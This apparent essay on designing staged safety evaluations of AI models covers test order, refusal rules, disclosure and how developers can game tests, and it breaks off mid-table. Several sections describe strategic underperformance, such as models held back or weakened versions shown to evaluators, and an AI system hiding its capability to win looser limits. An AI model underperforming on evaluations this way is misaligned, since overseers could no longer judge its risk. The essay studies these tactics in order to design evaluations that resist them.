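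- **After a clear on A**, the chance of an alarm on B falls to about 19%. The developer expects to gain 21.7 from B and accepts it.
- **After an alarm on A**, the chance of an alarm on B rises to about 44%. The developer expects to lose 16.4 from B and declines it.

A clears 72% of all models, so the developer expects to gain 0.72 × 21.7, or 15.6, more than the 11 it would expect if B came first. The regulator does much worse. Of the 200 dangerous models, 120 trigger an alarm on A and are never tested on B. They stay on the market because the probability of danger after an alarm on A is 42.9%, and an uninformed developer's refusal adds no evidence. B catches 72 of the other 80, so the regulator catches 36% of dangerous models.

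A tiered scheme that offers B only after an alarm on A does even worse, because the developer refuses in exactly those cases.

| Order and refusal rule | What the developer does | Dangerous models caught, of 200 | Developer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B first | Accepts B | 180 | 11 |
| A first, then B for everyone; refusing has no consequence | Accepts B only after a clear | 72 | 15.6 |
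| A first, then B only after an alarm; refusing has no consequence | Declines B | 0 | 0 |
| A first, then B for everyone; refusing B after an alarm blocks release | Accepts both | 180 | 11 |

In the last row, the developer expects to lose 16.4 if it takes B and is certain to lose 100 if it refuses, so it accepts and the regulator again catches 90% of dangerous models. A milder rule would also work, as long as the developer loses more than 16.4 by refusing. The extra safeguards in the earlier comparison of refusal rules, which carried a loss of 20, would therefore be enough, but a delay with a loss of 10 would not.

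A strict rule can also backfire, because a developer that anticipates it can refuse A. Suppose the evaluator offers B only after an alarm and blocks the release if the developer then declines. A developer that takes A has a 28% chance of having to take B on bad terms and no chance of earning the 50 on good ones. It expects to lose 4.6, so it refuses A and the regulator catches nothing. To prevent this, the regulator could also penalize refusing A by more than 4.6, or offer a modest reward for a clear result on A.

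The best order also depends on how much a clear result on B is worth to the developer.

| Value of a clear on B | Caught if B comes first | Caught if A comes first and refusing has no consequence | Caught if A comes first and refusing B after an alarm blocks release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 23 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 23 to 35 | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| 35 to 79 | 90% | 36% | 90% |
| 80 or more | 90% | 90% | 90% |

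When the value lies between 23 and 35, the evaluator has to start with A. The developer would refuse B at the outset, but a clear result on A reassures it enough to go on to B. Threatening to block its release would only make it refuse A too. An evaluator with no power over developers may therefore be right to start with A and accept the 36%.

All this applies to developers that learn about their models from the tests. A developer that already knows its model is dangerous faces a 90% chance of an alarm on B whatever A found, so the order has little effect on its decisions. The order matters most when the developer is unsure. The regulator has to choose the order and the refusal rule together. If the cheap test comes first, there must be some consequence for stopping after an alarm, but the whole sequence must still be attractive enough that the developer starts it.

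The evaluator could also withhold A's result from the developer until B has run, or keep the developer unsure which test comes next, but those choices are part of the disclosure rule.

### What if the developer can change the model between tests?

In the running example the model stays the same throughout. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* studies the opposite case, in which the agent can change before each test but can't refuse any. The agent has two qualities, which only it knows, and the principal accepts it only if it passes a test of each requirement. Larger changes reduce the agent's payoff more, and acceptance is worth the same to every agent. The principal's first aim is never to accept an unqualified agent, and her second is to accept as many qualified agents as she can.

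The order matters because meeting one of the two requirements may make it harder to meet the other, as happens in banking regulation. A bank needs enough liquid assets to meet a liquidity requirement, but extra assets lower its leverage ratio, which is its core capital divided by its total assets. If the regulator checks liquidity first, the bank can buy liquid assets for that check and sell them before the leverage check, which it couldn't do if the regulator checked both ratios at once.

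The best procedure depends on whether the agent fakes its qualities or really improves them. If it fakes them, it is best to give the tests in a fixed order, even though that order is the easiest to game. The principal has to make her tests stricter than her true requirements anyway, to keep out unqualified agents that fake. Some qualified agents then fail unless they exaggerate a little too, which takes less effort when they can satisfy one test at a time. Suppose acceptance is worth 1. A qualified agent won't take part if satisfying both strict tests together takes 1.2 in effort, but it will if satisfying them one after the other takes 0.85. With suitably strict tests, faking still takes every unqualified agent more effort than acceptance is worth.

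If the agent's improvements are real, the ranking reverses. The principal should run both tests at once and set them exactly at her true requirements, so that everyone who passes is qualified, either from the start or by improving. A fixed order does worse when the requirements conflict, because an agent can improve one quality for the first test and then give it up for the second. It passes both tests without meeting both requirements at the same time.

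A random order can match simultaneous testing if the agent never learns which test it has just taken and would rather meet both requirements at once than one after the other. When each order is equally likely, agents prefer to meet both at once as long as the requirements don't conflict too sharply (in the paper's geometry, the lines that mark the two requirements must meet at an angle of at least 30 degrees). If the agent learns which test came first, a fixed order is at least as good as a random one.

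For AI, faking would mean giving the evaluator a specially weakened version of the model, while real improvement would mean removing a dangerous capability from the version the developer plans to release. When agents can choose between the two and faking is easier, they all fake, so an evaluator can't assume that the improvements it sees will last.

Two safety requirements may not conflict much, since making a model worse at designing pathogens shouldn't make it better at breaking into networks. A conflict is more likely when a regulator also wants the model to be useful, for instance to network defenders. A developer could then tighten the model's filters for the safety test and loosen them for the usefulness test.

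The evaluator can stop this by requiring the same fixed version of the AI model for every test. This provides the main benefit of simultaneous testing, even if the tests run weeks apart. In the theoretical model, it would give up some protection against fakers, but only because the strict tests force qualified agents to exaggerate. An evaluator who doesn't want honest developers doctoring their models should accept that loss.

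The paper proves that one of the two fixed orders is best against faking, but which one depends on the population of agents, so the proof doesn't show that the cheap test should come first. The paper also finds that the order makes no difference when the agent has a single quality. But in the running example, where danger is a single quality, the order still matters because the developer can learn from test A and then refuse test B.

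Another of its results supports choosing tests as the evaluation goes along. If a test reveals the exact qualities the agent displays, and the principal picks the second test based on the result of the first, she can accept every qualified agent and no others, even when agents fake their qualities. This requires that any blend of two acceptable agents also be acceptable. The paper contrasts its approach with work by Deb and Stewart, who let the agent's hidden effort affect the agent's test results. They found that a principal sometimes does better with less informative tasks, a finding relevant to AI models that underperform on purpose.

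### Should the evaluator ask early or late?

Models change until their release, so an early result may be out of date when the regulator has to decide. A late result is more relevant but leaves less time to act on it. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) analyses when a decision-maker should ask for tests if the agent can also test privately and hide what it finds.

The motivating case is the American system for allocating donated livers. Transplant centres must update each patient's severity score on a schedule, every week for the sickest and less often for the others, and may also update it in between. A higher score moves the patient up the waiting list. Centres report increases promptly and tend to leave decreases until the deadline.

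The model has two periods. In each, the agent can take a test that reveals the current state with certainty, and it may learn the state by chance without testing. It can hide a result but can't falsify one. The decision comes at the end and should match the state at that time, but the agent always wants approval.

If the agent could be trusted, the decision-maker would never ask for an early test. When tests are moderately expensive, it would ask for a late test only if it had received no early report, good or bad. But an agent can exploit this plan by testing early on its own initiative and reporting the result only if it is good. The good report then excuses it from the late test.

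An invented example shows how large the resulting loss can be. Suppose an early version of a model has a 70% chance of being safe, and its status has a 20% chance of changing before release, in either direction. Each test costs the developer a fifth of what approval is worth to it, and the regulator a fifth of what a correct decision is worth. A developer that doesn't test still has a 20% chance of learning the model's status, perhaps from an outside researcher.

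| When the regulator asks for a late test | How the developer behaves | Correct decisions | Tests per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if there was no early report | Reports everything and tests only when asked | 97% | 80 |
| Only if there was no early report | Tests early and hides bad results | 81% | 100 |
| After a good early report or none | Reports everything and tests only when asked | 99% | 94 |

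A regulator would hope for the first row, but the developer does better by behaving as in the second. The regulator then approves many models based on good results that no longer hold. The third plan removes this incentive, because an early good result no longer excuses the developer from the late test. The regulator makes far fewer mistakes, and the developer runs slightly fewer tests than in the second row.

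Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez prove that this lopsided plan is best whenever costs are moderate for both sides and early testing would be worthwhile under the trusting plan. If early testing wouldn't be worthwhile and tests are expensive enough for the decision-maker, the decision-maker does better to approve after a good early report and save the cost of another test.

Whether good news or bad news calls for more evidence depends on who produced the first result. A developer has a strong motive to report only good news about its own model and none to invent bad news, so the regulator can believe bad news and require safeguards straight away, but needs more evidence after good news. Tiered testing, in which an alarm leads to the deep test, suits cases where an independent evaluator runs the first test and sees the result whatever it is, because the developer can't report selectively. The main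 reason to repeat a test that raised no alarm is then that the model may have changed since.

The plan also depends on the theoretical model's strict refusal rule, which gives an agent its worst outcome if it doesn't report a requested test. A government tester that can't delay or restrict a release can't make that threat, so a developer with a bad early result could ignore the late request and release its AI model anyway. That tester may do better to test early, while the developer is still willing, and then ask to repeat the test on the final version.

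### How much effort should go to the most severe dangers?

An evaluator with a limited budget also has to divide it between testing for dangers that current models are close to posing and testing for worse ones that may be further off. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, simulate this choice over successive generations of models. They place all dangers on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assume that each test checks for danger at a particular level, which it can miss, but never gives a false positive. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected, so it tends to be too low.

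Suppose that models become steadily more dangerous and that policymakers want to know when they pass level 5. If tests detect danger at a constant rate *k* per unit of the scale, the chance of missing a model that is *d* units past the threshold is

e^(−k × d).

At a rate of 0.5, a model at level 10 escapes detection 8% of the time. Bova and colleagues compare two scenarios, one with four times the rate of the other. On average, evaluators notice the crossing after half a step of AI progress at the higher rate and after one and a half steps at the lower rate.

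The results are worse if testing almost stops above level 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for tests of more severe dangers. When the detection rate there drops to 0.1, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 10% in the better scenario and 40% in the worse one. If evaluators instead test heavily only above level 6, they notice the crossing about one step later than they otherwise would. Until then, they greatly underestimate how dangerous models are becoming.

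If evaluators spend their whole budget on tests near the current frontier, they have to guess where the frontier is from earlier estimates that were too low. Their errors build up, and a sudden jump in capability can put models beyond the range of all the tests. If evaluators test only for a distant threshold, they don't see the trend towards it and may have no response ready when models reach it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between the two kinds of test. They add that evaluators who start late must spend more in less time to have even a moderate chance of detecting danger.

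The recommendation is sensible, but the numbers are only illustrative. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet infer detection rates from real evaluations, and dangers as different as those in biology and cybersecurity can't be measured on one scale.

Their model also leaves out refusals, which could produce the same gap as a lack of money. Suppose evaluators have tests with a detection rate of 0.5 at every level, but developers refuse four out of five of the tests above level 6. The detection rate above level 6 then falls to 0.1, and the chance of missing the crossing rises from 8% to about 41%. This assumes that developers refuse at random. If they refuse more often when their models are dangerous, the chance of a miss will be higher, but the refusals will be evidence of danger.

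Deadlines make the gap more likely. Bova and colleagues argue that competition pushes companies to keep testing short. If the quick tests come first, a fixed release date leaves less time for the deep tests at the end. An evaluator with 30 days could spend the first week on quick benchmarks and then not have enough time left for a threat simulation. It would be safer to agree on the date of the deep test before the sequence starts and prepare for it while the benchmarks are running.

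## Who should learn what, and when?

A disclosure rule combines five decisions, and an evaluator can make each one separately. For example, it can keep a test's questions secret but publish the results, or report refusals to the government but not to the public. More openness doesn't always help the evaluator, because a developer that learns more can prepare for a test or avoid it.

| What the evaluator reveals | Do developers accept more often? | How does it affect preparation? | What can outsiders infer? |
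|---|---|---|---|
| A test's content, before the developer answers | Yes, if they feared something worse | They can rehearse | Whether the test was any good, if they see the content too |
| The list of later tests | No, if a harsh test follows an alarm | They can get ready for every stage | Which results are missing |
| Results to the developer between stages | More often after a clear, less often after an alarm | They can repair the model or hide its weakness | A refusal hints at the earlier result |
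| Results to governments or the public | Only if publicity for a clear outweighs the harm from an alarm | They prepare harder, because more is at stake | How the model did |
| Offers and refusals | Yes if they are informed, perhaps not if they are uninformed | Little effect | Why a result is missing |

### What the developer hears

A developer needs to know something about a test before it can judge how burdensome the test will be and how likely it is to raise an alarm. But if the developer sees the questions, it can train the model on them. Suppose this training halves the share of dangerous models that trigger an alarm on test B, from 90% to 45%, and makes no difference to harmless ones. A clear result then lowers the probability of danger from 20% to 13.3%, instead of to 2.7%. It is safer to describe the subject, the access required and the method of scoring, and hold back the questions.

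The evaluator might also leave the pass mark uncertain. In *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, Lichtig and Mass study a receiver who can run a limited test on a sender, who sees which test she has chosen before deciding whether to disclose information. The most informative test would have no randomness, but the receiver's best test includes some because it gives the sender more reason to disclose. Lichtig and Mass interpret this as a strategic use of uncertain standards. An AI evaluator could announce that the pass mark will be either 40 or 60, then choose between them at random after the developer has decided what to report from its own tests. A developer that has privately measured a score of 50 then can't count on passing if it keeps quiet.

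Hiding the list of later tests gains the evaluator little. In the earlier scheme, an alarm on test A led to test B, and refusing B blocked the release. The developer expected to lose 4.6 by taking A. A developer that only suspects such a scheme, and thinks it 25% likely, still expects to lose about 1.2 by taking A. It refuses A because it gains nothing from taking it.

The evaluator may have better reason to hide the dates. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn that when evaluators work inside an AI company with access like an employee's, a predictable schedule gives the company time to tidy its documents and influence how its staff behave. Inspectors of nuclear sites and food factories often arrive unannounced for this reason. An AI company could agree to a visit within a certain period without knowing the day, though it may be less willing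 to accept such visits because arranging them at short notice is a burden.

Sharing results between stages matters most when the developer is uninformed. When the evaluator offered A first and refusing had no consequence, the developer declined B after every alarm on A, and the regulator caught only 72 of 200 dangerous models. An outsider who heard of such a refusal could also infer that A had raised an alarm. If the evaluator withholds A's result from the developer until B has run, the developer still puts the chance of an alarm on B at 26%. It expects to gain 11 by accepting B, so it accepts, and the regulator catches 180 dangerous models without threatening any consequence for refusal.

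This fails if the evaluator offers B only after an alarm, because the offer reveals the result. Offering B to every developer avoids this but makes A almost pointless. As a compromise, the evaluator could offer B after every alarm and, at random, after 30% of clears. An offer would then imply a 29% probability of danger instead of 42.9%, which is low enough for the developer to accept. The evaluator would run B on 496 of 1,000 models and catch 130 of the 200 dangerous ones. At the earlier prices, this costs 5,960, compared with 10,000 for running B on every model.

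Withholding results has drawbacks. If a clear result on B is worth only 23 to 35 to the developer, the developer will take B only after learning that A came out clear, so the evaluator should share that result. The developer may also be able to run A itself and learn the result anyway. Most importantly, the developer can't fix a fault it doesn't know about. Charnock and colleagues report that when METR found a bug that left some of Anthropic's AI agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. An evaluator that finds something urgent should tell the developer at once, even if the developer then refuses the remaining tests.

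### Confidential refusals

If the evaluator keeps offers, answers and results secret, outsiders learn nothing from a refusal. They see nothing whether the developer refuses or accepts, and whether or not the model is dangerous. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and their estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous stays at 20%. Only the evaluator raises its estimate, to 55.6% at the refusal rates used earlier.

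Suppose the evaluator offers test B for a random 500 of 1,000 models, and developers again refuse it for half of the dangerous models and a tenth of the harmless ones. The table shows the probability of danger that the public would assign to each model, assuming the disclosure rule doesn't change who refuses.

| What the public learns | Developer refused | No offer | Tested, alarm | Tested, clear |
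|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Only which models took the test | 25.4% | 25.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Results, but not offers | 25.4% | 25.4% | 55.6% | 1.5% |
| Results, offers and refusals | 55.6% | 20% | 55.6% | 1.5% |

When refusals are secret, suspicion falls on developers that never received an offer as well as on those that refused. Announcing only that a test took place is worse, because it lowers the public's estimate to 12.2% even for models that failed.

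Since some refusals come from government orders, the evaluator could publish who made each decision. If that is too sensitive, it could publish totals, such as 500 offers and 90 refusals. Outsiders couldn't tell which developers had refused, but they would know how much refusals had narrowed the group behind the published results.

### If the developer can hide its results

Most developers would presumably like to publish reassuring results and hide alarming ones. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study which test a seller chooses when it can hide bad results. The seller initially knows no more than buyers do, and it chooses a test in private. Any test may fail to produce a usable result, so a seller with a bad result can claim that its test produced none. Buyers learn which test the seller used only if it discloses the result, and they pay what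 they expect the product to be worth.

DeMarzo and colleagues prove that the seller picks the test that makes silence look worst, which they call the minimum principle. To see why, suppose tests A and B are both free and each fails to produce a result a fifth of the time. The public assigns a silent developer's model a 32.1% probability of danger if it expects developers to use A and hide alarms, and 45.1% if it expects them to use B and hide alarms, because an alarm on B is worse news.

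Now suppose the public expects A and one developer secretly takes B. If B comes out clear, the developer publishes the result and the public's estimate falls to 2.7%. Otherwise the developer says nothing, and the public, still assuming it took A, puts the estimate at 32.1%. The developer's average estimate is 14.7%, lower than the 20% it would get by using A. Other developers have the same reason to switch, so the public comes to expect B. A developer that secretly went back to A would then raise its average to about 25%.

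The right to hide results can therefore lead developers to choose the stronger test. But they have no reason to seek more detail than they need to distinguish themselves from developers who disclose no results. If simple pass/fail tests are cheaper or more reliable, DeMarzo and colleagues expect them to dominate the market.

Sellers also choose pass marks that are too low. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a quarter of tests produce no result. Developers then choose a pass mark of 33. Half of all models pass, with an average score of 67, while those without a published pass average 33. The public treats a model that passes with a score of 35 as if it scored 67, although its score is much closer to the average for models without a published pass.

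If a regulator raised the pass mark to 58, the models that pass would average 79, the silent ones would average 37, and the average squared error of the public's estimates would fall by about a fifth. DeMarzo and colleagues show that the best pass mark is halfway between those two averages. If testing is costly, a small increase also saves money, because fewer sellers take the test.

A less precise test can also be an improvement. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) considers a certifier that charges sellers of unknown quality for its services. It concludes that a regulator who wants as much transparency as possible would choose a less precise test than the certifier would, because more sellers would then obtain certificates and disclose them. Regulators therefore need to know how many developers a change in the test would attract or drive away.

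The model of DeMarzo and colleagues best fits tests that a company runs or commissions itself, whereas in a staged evaluation the evaluator chooses the test. The model also shows that publishing refusals puts pressure on informed developers but may remove an uninformed developer's reason to be tested. In the example with a pass mark of 33, an uninformed developer expects an average reputation of 50 if it takes the test and 33 if it doesn't, so it would accept a burden of up to 17 points. If the public could see that it had never taken a test, its reputation would stay at 50 and it would avoid any test that imposed a burden.

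### Compulsory disclosure

A duty to disclose results can discourage testing for a similar reason. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes a paradox in which a seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When sellers may keep quiet, unravelling gives them a reason to test their products and publish the results. When the law requires sellers to reveal everything they know, and they obey, buyers can infer that a silent seller doesn't know its product's quality, so a seller can skip the test and sell at the average price.

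Polinsky and Shavell (2012) conclude in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that either compulsory disclosure or a right to silence can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives consumers more of what firms know, but firms find out less. Suppose only a quarter of developers would run test B under compulsory disclosure, while all would run it under a right to silence. With compulsory disclosure, developers find 45 of the 200 dangerous models and the public hears about each one. With a right to silence, they find 180 and the public hears about none. The right to silence is better only if developers repair the dangerous models they find, even though they could sell them without telling anyone.

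Liability for harm can remove this dilemma. Polinsky and Shavell find in a 2006 working paper that the two rules are equivalent under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, even if it was careful. If firms are liable only for negligence, the choice between the rules still matters.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure leads people to gather too much information, and that it is desirable to make sellers disclose. Only buyers may need a right to keep quiet, to encourage them to look for useful information. On this view, some of the testing that a duty to disclose discourages would have been wasteful.

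Shavell's result assumes that the seller knows no more than the buyer before investigating. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a homeowner suspects that there is water under her foundations. If she must disclose a surveyor's report, she may skip the survey so that buyers can't tell her house from sound ones, even though houses like hers most need inspection. Owners of sound houses may order unnecessary surveys to show that their houses don't have the problem. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous could avoid testing for the same reason as the first homeowner.

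Bar-Gill and Porat still prefer compulsory disclosure in their basic model, because sellers with a right to silence never volunteer bad news, so buyers don't know that they need to make repairs. The case for a right to silence is stronger when the seller can make repairs before the sale, as an AI developer can. They also consider requiring disclosure only after the parties sign the contract, which discourages testing less than requiring it before the sale. This could work for a house, because the buyer can still repair the foundations, but it works less well for AI, because a released model could cause harm before anyone outside the company hears the bad news.

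When developers run tests themselves, a regulator could require them to report the results to the government immediately but delay publication until they have repaired the model. This would reduce the commercial harm from a bad result but not the fear of restrictions. An outside evaluator sees the result of any test it runs, so the developer can stay ignorant only by refusing the test. The refusal rule must therefore give the developer a reason to accept it.

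### Telling a patient after a refusal

A promise about what someone will learn after refusing a test can change whether they refuse. *Information Greenhouse* (Chen, 2026) studies a patient who avoids a test for an illness because bad news would be painful. His doctor can't make him take the test, but she controls what he hears about how he would fare if he were sick and went untreated. She commits in advance to what she will tell him before the test, after a bad result, and after a refusal.

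It is best for the doctor to have promised that if the patient refuses the test, she will tell him everything about his chances of being healthy in the end, so that refusing doesn't let him stay comfortably uncertain. Suppose his peace of mind is the square root of his estimated chance of being healthy, and taking the test is worth 0.71 to him. If he would hear nothing after refusing, his estimate would stay at 53% and his peace of mind would be 0.73, so he refuses. If the doctor would instead tell him whether the true chance is 81% or 25%, which he considers equally likely, his peace of mind after refusing would be either 0.9 or 0.5, or 0.70 on average, so he takes the test.

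Otherwise, what the doctor should say depends on how the patient reacts to fear. If the worst prognosis would frighten him into taking the test, she should warn him beforehand. If it would deter him, she should promise to give him partly reassuring information after a bad result, which Chen calls an information greenhouse. She has to be able to commit to this promise, because once he has taken the test she would rather alarm him into accepting treatment.

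The analogy with AI developers fails because a company avoids testing out of concern about delay, lost sales and restrictions, rather than dread. After refusing a test, it might welcome free information about its model. When the burden of the test is physical rather than psychological, Chen finds that the doctor should warn the patient in advance and that promising comfort afterwards is never best. Comfort would also be dangerous in AI evaluation because a falsely reassuring report could expose other people to the model's risks, whereas a falsely reassured patient mainly risks his own health.

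A promise to inform the public could work better. In the earlier example, an uninformed developer whose loss grew with the square of public suspicion lost 400 by refusing a test. It would lose about 600 by taking test A, because the result could make its reputation much worse. If the evaluator promises to run A on the released model after a refusal and publish the result, the developer also loses about 600 by refusing, so it no longer has a reason to refuse A. The evaluator must be able to run the test without the developer's help, as it could with a test on Fable 5.1 with its public safeguards in place.

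### What should evaluators publish?

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure for embedded assessments: nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, and a detailed report with the supporting evidence. They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove a narrow range of sensitive material, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the removals affected its conclusions. If the developer refused a request for information, it would have to give the evaluator a specific reason.

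Current practice gives developers more control. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Their report describes the limits on their access and the significance of the redactions. But the publication terms let OpenAI remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

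Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of an assessment's findings, though its purpose and dates would still become public. They expect the clause to encourage developers to participate but also to keep bad news from the public. The clause may protect developers less than they hope, because sceptical readers will take a blocked report as a sign of alarming findings unless developers often block reports for other reasons.

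The case for secrecy is stronger for biological tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information among three audiences.

| Audience | Examples of what it would receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted experts, companies and agencies | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis |
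| Those responsible for the model's safety | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test questions |

The Forum would allow wider disclosure of a vulnerability once the developer had fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. It would also allow the tier to depend on the result. If a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, evaluators might publish only the overall level of risk. Some experts want more detail than usual when a developer claims its model lacks a capability.

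These adjustments are sensible, but they can reveal what they are meant to hide. If evaluators publish details after good results and brief summaries after bad ones, readers can infer from a brief summary that the result was bad. That may be acceptable when the public should know the level of risk but not the method of attack. If even the result is sensitive, evaluators need to use the same short format for every model.

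Secrecy also lets evaluators reuse a test, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that companies have sometimes tested several versions of a model to fit particular benchmarks of general ability, and that something similar might happen with safety tests. They and the Forum ask for an example question in public reports, which shows readers what the test is like without revealing all the questions.

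McCaslin and colleagues argue mainly for publishing the details of how a test worked. Without those details, they argue, governments can't tell whether they are being too cautious or not cautious enough, and other researchers can't find the mistakes. McCaslin and colleagues also point to companies that misled the public with selected evidence, such as Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years.

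The STREAM standard, written after consultation with 23 experts, is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. It covers which version of the model the evaluator tested, which safeguards were on, how many times the test ran and how people performed on the same questions. It also covers what result would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out, and whether the developer recorded its criteria in advance. This information makes it harder for a developer to reinterpret an alarming result after seeing it. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a weak test can still score well if the developer describes it fully.

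When details are hazardous, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. Neither the Forum's tiers nor the STREAM checklist covers tests that a developer declined. The same body could confirm how many tests the evaluator offered, how many the developer refused and who made the decision, without revealing the questions.

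## Can a developer game the sequence?

A developer can game a staged evaluation if it controls how well its model performs in the early tests. Suppose an alarm on test A leads to an offer of test B, and refusing B blocks the release. The evaluator would notice if a developer that dislikes these terms refused A. But the developer could accept A and make the model do badly, so that A raises no alarm and the evaluator never offers B. No refusal rule applies, because the developer hasn't refused anything.

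Economists call a similar problem in the workplace the ratchet effect. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) describes a worker who is reluctant to reveal how capable they are because they expect the manager to respond by assigning more work or cutting the wage rate. For an AI developer, the response might be a harder test, stricter safeguards or a delayed release.

### How much would a developer hold back?

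In *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, Tian analyzes a simple case with two dates. At the first date, an AI system with true capability η (eta) takes a test and shows performance *a*. It can show less than its true capability but never more. Holding back carries a penalty of (η − *a*)²/2, which grows faster as the gap widens. If the result has no later consequences, the system's best choice is to show its full capability, so *a* = η.

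At the second date, an overseer decides whether to deploy the system, and a higher score makes deployment less likely. Let λ (lambda) stand for the expected later cost of each extra unit of performance. The system then wants to minimise

(η − *a*)²/2 + λ*a*.

Holding back one more unit gains the system λ and loses it η − *a*, so it stops holding back when the two are equal. It therefore shows *a* = η − λ, or zero if λ is greater than η.

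The algebra is the same if a developer makes this choice for its model. For the developer, the downsides of holding back might include the work of weakening the model, the risk of getting caught, and lost sales if customers see a poor score.

Tian's λ is the product of the value of later deployment, how much each point of score reduces the chance of deployment, the probability that the overseer learns the score, and a discount for waiting. Suppose that permission to release is worth 2,000 to a developer, each point lowers the chance of permission by one percentage point, the evaluator passes half of all scores to the regulator, and there is no discount. Then λ is 10, and a model with a true capability of 60 scores 50. If the evaluator passes on every score, λ doubles and the same model scores 40, so the regulator sees more scores but each is less accurate.

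An evaluator who knows that λ is 10 can add 10 to each score. The correction fails only for the weakest models, because every model with a capability of 10 or less scores zero.

An evaluator who doesn't know λ has a harder problem. Suppose half of all developers hold nothing back and the other half have a λ of 20. A score of 45 could then come from a model with a capability of either 45 or 65. Adding the average λ of 10 gives an estimate of 55, which is wrong by 10 points in both cases. If models above 60 are dangerous, the evaluator can't tell whether this one is. Running the same test again won't help, because either model would score 45 again.

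*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this problem in general. Borrowers, for example, open and close accounts to improve their credit scores, and some do so more readily than others. A bank sees only the score, which reflects both a borrower's reliability and their skill at manipulation. Frankel and Kartik advise decision-makers to commit to reacting less strongly to the data than will later seem justified. People then have less reason to manipulate the data, so the data become more accurate.

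The same reasoning applies when developers want low scores. Suppose a regulator adds safeguards in proportion to a model's score and wants them to match the model's true capability. Suppose also that if the regulator added one point of safeguards per point of score, the amount developers held back on the tests would vary between them as much as capability itself does. Even if the regulator corrects for the average amount held back, its errors depend heavily on how many points of safeguards it adds per point of score.

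| Safeguards added per point of score | Average squared error, compared with ignoring the scores |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 100% |
| 0.68 points | 32% |
| 0.59 points | 29% |

A regulator that takes each score at face value does no better than one that ignores them all. If it keeps adjusting its rule to fit the latest scores, the strength of its reaction settles at 0.68. It does best by committing to 0.59, but it will be tempted to break that commitment because the scores are then manipulated less and would justify a reaction of 0.74. Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylised, so the advice to react less than the scores justify matters more than the exact numbers.

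Staged evaluations usually have a threshold instead of a sliding scale. Suppose that a score of 50 or more on the first test leads to a deep test, which is as bad for the developer as a loss of 50. Holding back 10 points brings a loss of 10²/2, which is also 50. Developers of models with a true capability between 50 and 60 will therefore keep their scores just below the threshold. An evaluator who saw many scores of 49 and none from 50 to 60 would have good reason to be suspicious, but couldn't tell which of the 49s were false.

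If the deep test is equally burdensome for every developer, the evaluator can solve this by lowering the threshold to 40. Developers with models between 40 and 50 will then hold their scores below 40, but every model above 50 will go on to the deep test, as the evaluator wanted. If the burden varies between developers, no single threshold will achieve this. Keeping the threshold secret would help, for the same reason that an uncertain pass mark does.

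The score is informative in these examples because a system loses something by holding back. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers an AI system that can hide its capability without any direct loss but can't fake one it lacks. An overseer evaluates the system and then limits what it may do. The system gains from a low score only if it brings looser limits.

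If more capable systems are better aligned with what people want, the overseer can give them more freedom. They then have no reason to score low, and the overseer does as well as if it already knew everything about them. If more capable systems are less well aligned, the overseer wants to restrict them more. Suppose the ideal limit is 0.8 for a weaker system and 0.6 for a stronger one. The stronger system can get 0.8 by scoring low. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the evaluation is then useless, because the overseer can do no better than set one limit for every system.

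Most policies on dangerous capabilities resemble the second case, since they require more safeguards for more capable models. They can still work if developers lose something by holding a model back, and the evaluator can try to increase that loss.

### Is the most informative test still the best one?

Deb and Stewart (2018), in *Optimal adaptive testing*, ask which tasks an examiner should set when a candidate can fail on purpose. The examiner sets a fixed number of tasks one at a time, can base each on the earlier results, and then passes or fails the candidate. The candidate knows their own ability, wants to pass and chooses how hard to try on each task. The candidate doesn't mind making an effort, and the examiner can't see how hard they try. Trying harder makes success more likely, up to a limit set by ability.

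A candidate might fail an early task to get easier ones later. Deb and Stewart give the example of a job applicant who feigns ignorance on one question to avoid more damaging follow-up questions.

They show that this temptation disappears under two conditions. The first is that one task is more informative than all the others, in a slightly weaker sense than Blackwell's. The second, which they call group monotonicity, is that no bad candidate is better at any task than a good one. When both hold, the examiner should set the most informative task every time and pass anyone who succeeds more than a fixed number of times. The order of successes doesn't matter, so a candidate gains nothing by failing early and should always try their hardest.

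Without group monotonicity, a less informative task can be better. Deb and Stewart give an example with one task and three types of candidate, shown here for 1,000 people.

| Type of candidate | Number | Chance of success at the first task | Chance of success at the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, stronger at the first task | 300 | 50% | 35% |
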